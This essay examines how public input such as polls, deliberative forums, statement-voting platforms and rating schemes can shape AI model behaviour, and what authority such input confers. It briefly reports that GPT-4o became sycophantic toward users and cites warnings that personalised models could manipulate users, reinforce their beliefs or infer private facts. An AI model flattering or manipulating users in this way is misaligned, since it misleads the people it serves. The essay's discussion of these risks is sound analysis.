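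Defenders of deliberative polls can reply that the first figure isn't a pure record of public opinion either, since people often answer survey questions about things they have barely thought about. Organisers should publish both figures, because the second seems to be a better reason for adopting a policy and the first seems more useful for predicting how people will react to it.

The sample may also be unrepresentative from the start. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found that people were less willing to take part when they learned that the process would use AI, and that the effect depended on their attitudes to AI. A forum about AI that runs on an AI-assisted platform, as the November 2025 forum did, could therefore put off some of the sceptics it most needs to hear from.

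The organisers' choice of subject matters too. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed an OpenAI programme that funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

### Choosing statements that represent everyone

Statement-voting platforms such as Polis, which *Collective Constitutional AI* used, require much less of people. The software reports statements that capture the main points of view, but only from those that somebody submitted, and the best compromise may not be among them.

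*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to write new statements and a voting procedure to choose among them. Suppose 100 people have described their views on abortion and the final list, called a slate, has room for five statements. Each statement should represent 20 people. The procedure looks for a statement and 20 people who would all rate it highly, making the lowest of their ratings as high as possible. It adds the statement to the slate, sets those 20 people aside and repeats with the remaining 80.

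This guarantees what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation, which means that no 20 people can all rate some other statement at or above a certain level, such as "excellent", while all rating their assigned statement below that level. Consider any 20 people who all rate the same statement excellent, and the round in which the procedure first set aside one of them. All 20 were still available, so the procedure could have chosen that statement. It must have chosen one that the 20 people it set aside in that round rated at least as highly, so the member it set aside rated their assigned statement excellent too.

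The proof assumes that the model can write the best possible statement and predict everyone's ratings perfectly. In a test on a seven-point scale, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were off by 0.93 points on average. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) proved a version of the guarantee that weakens gradually as such errors grow.

Fish and colleagues built a slate of five statements on abortion from the answers of 100 Americans and showed it to another 100. They matched 20 of the new participants to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Eighty-four people said their statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally, and only one gave a rating below "well". For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for five representative statements based on the same answers. With that slate, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings and three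 rated their statement below "well". Most of the success therefore seems to come from the language model, and the voting procedure adds a little. The procedure's main attraction is that people can check whether it has represented every large enough group. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the slate alongside their own statements, and rejecting it if such a group has been left out.

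A slate also needs to show how common each view is. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, a slate with one statement for each represents everyone but makes the split look even. Boehmer and colleagues' version gives each view a share of the text in proportion to its supporters, so the majority view would get nine-tenths of the words. Even a perfectly proportional slate only describes a public's views. If three of its statements favour parental alerts and two oppose them, the developer still has to decide what the chatbot does.

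### How raters and rating scales change a model

Simpler changes to ordinary ratings can also affect the trained model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot replies to gender-related prompts. Participants scored toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained seven language models on different versions of the ratings.

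Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness scores by 0.049, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised them by 0.046. Demographic labels predict an individual annotator's views poorly, and people within these groups disagreed a good deal. But a small average difference between groups is enough to change how a model behaves when it learns from many people.

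How the researchers processed the toxicity ratings made a larger difference.

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Every rating, converted to three points | 0.225 |
| Every rating except neutral ones, converted to two points | 0.198 |
| Average rating for each reply | 0.229 |
| Majority rating for each reply | 0.158 |
| One person's rating for each reply | 0.146 |
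| Only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. That is probably true, but some of these methods also discarded a lot of data. Raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the replies, so requiring full agreement left very little to train on. Comparing the average rating with the majority rating is fairer, because both give one rating per reply. The average did much better, which suggests that degrees of approval matter as well as the amount of data. The comparison of scales doesn't show how people would have answered a two-point question, because everybody answered on five points and the researchers merged the answers afterwards.

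A less toxic model isn't necessarily more representative. GPT-4o mini scored the toxicity of every trained model's replies. It agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time, but it applied a single standard of toxicity to a subject on which the participants disagreed.

### Giving different people different answers

Some disagreements don't need a collective answer. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. If 60 per cent of people like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful caveats, a model that adapts to each user can satisfy both groups. Halpern and colleagues describe ways to do this without a separate model for each person. Their methods treat each person's preferences as a mixture of a few common patterns and estimate the mixture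 from a handful of choices.

Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent on a test of personalised writing. Such tests don't show whether personalisation is good for people over time. A model that learns what one user enjoys could become sycophantic towards that user, much as GPT-4o did towards users in general. Gârbacea also warns that personalised models could manipulate people, reinforce their beliefs and infer private facts such as their health or politics. She proposes letting users inspect, correct and delete what a model has learned about them, and making sure they still see opposing views.

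Offering several settings is simpler and needs less personal information. Suppose 40 users want short replies, 35 want medium ones and 25 want long ones. A single length suits at most 40 of them, two lengths suit at most 75, and three could suit everyone. People who never open the settings still get the default, so the developer has to choose it carefully. Asking users what they want when they first use the assistant may help. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants in the November 2025 forum wanted agents to fit their culture, but preferred to say what they wanted rather than have the agent infer it from their location or language. Asking also avoids treating every user as the average person in their country.

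A chatbot can also present several views in one reply. When a CoVal prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants wanted the arguments on both sides so that users could decide for themselves. This works well for policy questions, but it will annoy people who want a verdict. Giving a rare view equal space can also make it look common. This approach doesn't work when the assistant has to act. For example, the assistant can't both alert a parent and keep the conversation secret.

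Gârbacea would let users personalise style, tone and level of detail freely, but would require safeguards for sensitive or value-laden topics. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm to others would stay the same for everyone. The boundary is harder to draw when one user's personal choice also affects somebody else. A teenager might set the assistant to keep secrets while a parent sets it to send alerts. Only one of these settings can apply, so somebody has to choose between them.

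## What a public signal authorises

Learning what most people want from parental alerts doesn't establish who gets to decide whether an assistant sends them. A public wish and the authority to act on it can each exist without the other. In November 2026, voters in Illinois opposed data centres in seven local measures, but officials didn't have to act on the results because all seven measures were non-binding. In California, companies must send parental alerts because the legislature passed the state's chatbot law and the governor signed it, although Californians never voted on alerts.

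### What winning an election authorises

Dahl rejected most claims to a mandate, but he thought that an election gives a president "the legitimate authority, right, and opportunity" to try to get policies adopted by constitutional means. It gives every member of Congress the same right. The president and members of Congress may each argue that a policy is good for the public and that most citizens support it, but none of them has special authority to say what the election meant.

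Suppose two senators elected on the same day in 2026 disagree about whether voters want chatbots to alert parents. One can introduce a bill to require alerts and the other can vote against it, and neither has to prove what voters meant. If the bill becomes law, it binds companies because Congress followed the constitutional process. Dahl didn't claim that such a law would match what most people prefer.

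John F. Kennedy won the 1960 presidential election with less than half of the popular vote. According to Theodore Sorensen, an adviser whom Dahl quotes, Kennedy considered even a one-vote margin a mandate. Such a margin gives the winner the full powers of the office, but it is hardly evidence that the country wants the winner's policies.

An election gives the winner authority for a fixed term, even if opinion turns within a month, while a poll becomes weaker evidence as people change their minds. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded to design methods of public input found that opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day.

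Many political philosophers think that a vote can bind people because the procedure was fair, whatever the voters meant. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argued that people who disagree about justice still need a single law, and that majority voting lets them choose one by counting their votes equally, without treating anyone's opinion as worth less. On this view, a law's authority doesn't depend on a popular will, so Riker's doubts about a popular will don't threaten that authority.

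Fairness alone doesn't seem to be enough to give a procedure authority. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pass an alert law would give both sides the same chance. David Estlund used the coin toss in *Democratic Authority* (2008) to argue that a democratic procedure must also tend to make better decisions than chance. If Estlund is right, lawmakers have a reason to find out what people know and want, but the legislature, not the survey, still has the authority to decide.

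Constitutional rights limit which popular policies even a fairly elected legislature can enact. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) argues that the most powerful way to influence a model's behaviour is through the documents that set out its values, but that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits government regulation of their contents. A federal law dictating which political opinions a chatbot may express would probably face a court challenge even if 80 per cent of Americans supported it.

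Distinguishing what the public wants from what it has authorised also helps in judging complaints that a government is ignoring the public. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) calls the Trump administration's approach to AI undemocratic, partly because most Americans in the Quinnipiac poll wanted safety standards even if they slowed development. President Trump had threatened to use criminal and regulatory powers against AI companies that tried to slow down. By Dahl's standard, going against a poll isn't undemocratic in itself, because winning office gives a president the right to pursue unpopular policies by constitutional means.

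Austin's objection to the means is more convincing. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the president and the heads of the largest AI companies had agreed on safety standards. Austin points out that these arrangements involved no legislative choice, transparent process or public vote, and that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes while threatening to prosecute the rest.

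### What a company gains by asking the public

A company owns its chatbot's model and may decide how the model behaves, within the law, without running a poll. A survey can help it choose better but gives it no new rights. The company's interpretation of its own survey also has no special authority, just as a politician's interpretation of an election has none.

But Dahl's answer depends on constitutional means, and a company has no close equivalent. An elected official faces opponents with their own authority, courts that can strike down a decision, and another election. Austin cites a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the world should accept some bad outcomes in return for AI's benefits and people's agency, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Users who dislike an assistant can leave, which gives them some influence, but much less if rival assistants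 behave the same way. A parent who has never used the assistant doesn't have that option.

### What OpenAI did with its survey

OpenAI's survey about its Model Spec shows how many decisions a company makes between hearing from the public and changing a rule. The researchers focused on the largest gaps between participants' rankings and the Model Spec Ranker's, and turned them into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought the Ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher drafted the changes, and a reasoning model judged whether participants' written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address the idea behind each one.

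By reading the responses by hand, the researcher picked up things that the automated version missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want the assistant to notice an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But reading by hand would take too long with many more participants. The automated version depends on how the Ranker interprets the Spec, so a different underlying model could produce different proposals from the same answers.

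OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that don't show up in a single conversation. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred some, and set aside others on grounds of principle or feasibility.

| Proposal | What OpenAI did | Reason |
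|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, even about a specific politician or party | Adopted it | The earlier wording left room for interpretation |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Didn't adopt it | Large-scale targeting of individuals is a substantial risk |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred it | Safeguards needed more research and product work |

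OpenAI had a good reason to be cautious about tailored political content. The survey asked only about single replies, and a participant who likes one tailored message may not want a campaign to send a million different ones. LLMBase, an AI website, similarly says that people may not fully evaluate safety considerations in a brief ranking exercise. On erotica, participants agreed with what OpenAI already intended to allow, and the company still waited. All three decisions may have been right, but participants had no way to appeal them.

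OpenAI also said that it was less likely to adopt a change to a rule higher in the Spec's hierarchy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that neither users nor outside developers can override the hard rules, which mostly forbid things such as contributing to catastrophic harm, while defaults, such as the assistant's tone, give way to a user's instructions. The public therefore had less influence over the rules that bind everybody than over those that many users could change for themselves.

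The highest rules should arguably be hard to change. A thousand people's rankings of chatbot replies are weak evidence about how to prevent a bomb attack, and countries make their constitutions harder to amend than ordinary laws. But Congress can't change the US Constitution alone, because three-quarters of the states must agree. At OpenAI, by contrast, any employee can propose a change to the Spec, and a group from different parts of the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs, along with problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products.

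Some reasons for rejecting a popular proposal may have little to do with the public's interests. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which followed the survey, lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of its three goals. That is a normal aim for a business, and publishing it was honest, but it means a proposal could fail because it would embarrass OpenAI, even if it would serve users well.

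Participants never saw the final wording. OpenAI acknowledged that its interpretation might not match what they meant, and that it could only find out by going back to ask people about a proposed change and its effects on the model. This would be a fairly easy improvement. OpenAI could show the same participants the old and new rules on political content, with replies written under each, and ask which rule they had wanted.

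In other rounds of public input, the company also kept the final decision. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The results led to some changes in the Spec, although OpenAI said the studies didn't yet reflect broad perspectives. When it released the CoVal dataset in 2026, OpenAI wrote that the criteria represent the participants' views, not its own, and that it doesn't claim they perfectly show what all people want. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, participants supplied the principles but had no vote on the finished document.

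### Fair treatment, social roles and existing institutions

Some philosophers and AI researchers doubt that an assistant should follow majority preferences, even when a company has measured them perfectly. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The teenager may instruct the assistant to tell nobody, with the intention of avoiding punishment, but has an interest in staying alive. Gabriel argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements. The paper considers three possible sources: widely shared ideas about human rights, principles that people would choose without knowing their own position in society, and methods from social choice theory.

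Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), develop this into a view of alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. They criticise two common targets for alignment: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both are incomplete when several people are involved, since an assistant can't tell from "be helpful" whether to help a teenager or their parent. Both also neglect the need to justify an AI system's behaviour to the people it affects, who may hold very different values. They would instead align AI with principles produced by fair processes.

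This can lead to a different policy from adding up preferences. Suppose 97 of every 100 teenagers who trigger an alert have parents who would help, and the other three have parents who would hurt them. A rule that always alerts a parent could easily win a vote and might also have the highest average utility. But it would be very hard to justify to those three teenagers, especially if the assistant could contact another adult when a teenager reports violence at home. The difficulty with this approach is that people who disagree about alerts may also disagree about which process would settle the matter fairly.

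Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, they argue, so a record of preferences leaves out what matters most. Combining many people's preferences may then fail to show what is valuable, what makes people better off or what is morally acceptable.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that developers confuse people's judgments about whether a reply meets a particular norm with their preferences, all things considered, between replies. A mother might prefer that a school counsellor tell her everything her son says, yet judge that a good counsellor would keep most of it private. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rely on her judgment rather than her preference. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and everyone with a relevant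 stake should negotiate and agree those standards. A homework helper and a crisis counsellor could then have different rules about alerting parents.

Public input would still be useful on this account, but surveys would ask different questions. A survey could ask what a good crisis counsellor should do when a teenager asks for secrecy, instead of which reply the respondent likes best. It is less clear what should happen if parents and teenagers disagree. Somebody would then need the authority to decide, and an account of which standards are best doesn't give anyone that authority.

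Johannes Himmelreich argued in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) that involving more people in more decisions about AI is often the wrong remedy. Participation takes time and money, and these demands can create injustices. It can also duplicate the work of existing governments, and participants may overlook serious moral problems. Himmelreich doubts that these decisions generally need the kind of legitimacy that broad participation is supposed to provide. He would rather make the agencies and officials who carry out public decisions more democratic.

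For parental alerts, that could mean a child-protection agency that drafts a standard, hears from families and doctors, and answers to elected legislators. This seems better than asking each company to run its own democratic process. But it depends on institutions that act, and Austin describes a gridlocked Congress that has left companies to fill the gap.

### The case for rough public input

The best argument for public input is that without it, a few developers decide how AI behaves. Bachmann and colleagues argue that the people affected by AI should have some control over those decisions. People at the same company may also share blind spots, which even an imperfect sample of outsiders can reveal.

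Bachmann and colleagues anticipate that developers might override the public by calling a disputed choice technical. They therefore want people to decide democratically whose preferences should count for more at each stage, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Somebody would still have to appoint the council. An existing legislature could do so, which would bring the proposal closer to Himmelreich's than it first appears.

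The Democracy Levels Framework grades public involvement from minimal consultation to substantive collective control. OpenAI's survey seems much closer to consultation, since the company kept the final decision. Consultation can still improve the rules, as it may have done with the change on political content.

A company that consults the public may wrongly present this as public control over its AI. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls the resulting false sense of ethical compliance "alignment-washing". The paper is mainly about annotators, who, like judges, have to apply abstract principles that are vague or conflict. Current methods leave them a great deal of discretion that nobody examines. A public could approve every principle in a constitution and still have little influence if unknown annotators decide which principle to follow when two conflict.

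Rough public input is a better source of information than a developer's unchecked judgment, provided the developer reports it honestly. But it doesn't give the developer more authority, however many people are asked.

### Checking a claim to authority

To judge how much authority a public process has, it helps to ask who set the question, who is bound by the answer, who can contest how it is interpreted, and what protects minorities. A company's survey differs sharply from a binding vote or a law on these points.

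| | Binding local vote on a data centre ban | California's chatbot law | OpenAI's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the question | Residents or local officials | Elected legislators | OpenAI |
| Who is bound | The town and developers who want to build there | Companies that operate chatbots covered by the law | Nobody, although users live with the resulting rules |
| Who can contest it | Courts and later voters | Courts, legislators and later voters | Anyone can criticise it, but OpenAI decides |
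| What protects minorities | State law and constitutional rights | Constitutional rights | OpenAI's own policies and the general law |

A company can give up some control over which questions the public is asked. The 1,000 American participants in the 2023 survey run with OpenAI helped set the agenda for a later online forum, according to a speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital participation. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, goes further and proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Its independence would help keep the companies from choosing questions that suit them. But the assembly could only advise them unless governments gave its decisions legal force or the companies agreed to follow them.

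A company could also bind itself before it sees the answers. For example, it could promise to adopt any change that two-thirds of participants in every region support, unless it publishes a specific safety objection within 60 days. The company would keep its veto but would have to use it openly. It should also say whom the rule will affect, because 1,000 people who read English may be choosing defaults for many people who don't.

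Publishing the data lets outsiders check how the company interpreted it, and CoVal makes some of this checking possible. Outsiders have more power if someone independent can also order a correction. Austin reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate safety testing and incident reports. The companies say they modelled it on FINRA, which regulates American brokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, but Austin notes that the new body does not answer to one.

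Minorities need protection that doesn't depend on majority support in the next survey. A developer could write an exception for teenagers with violent parents into a chatbot's hard rules, where users can't switch it off. But OpenAI or any other developer could remove it from the next edition of the rules, even if the affected teenagers objected. If the exception were in a statute, the company would have to persuade a legislature to change the law.
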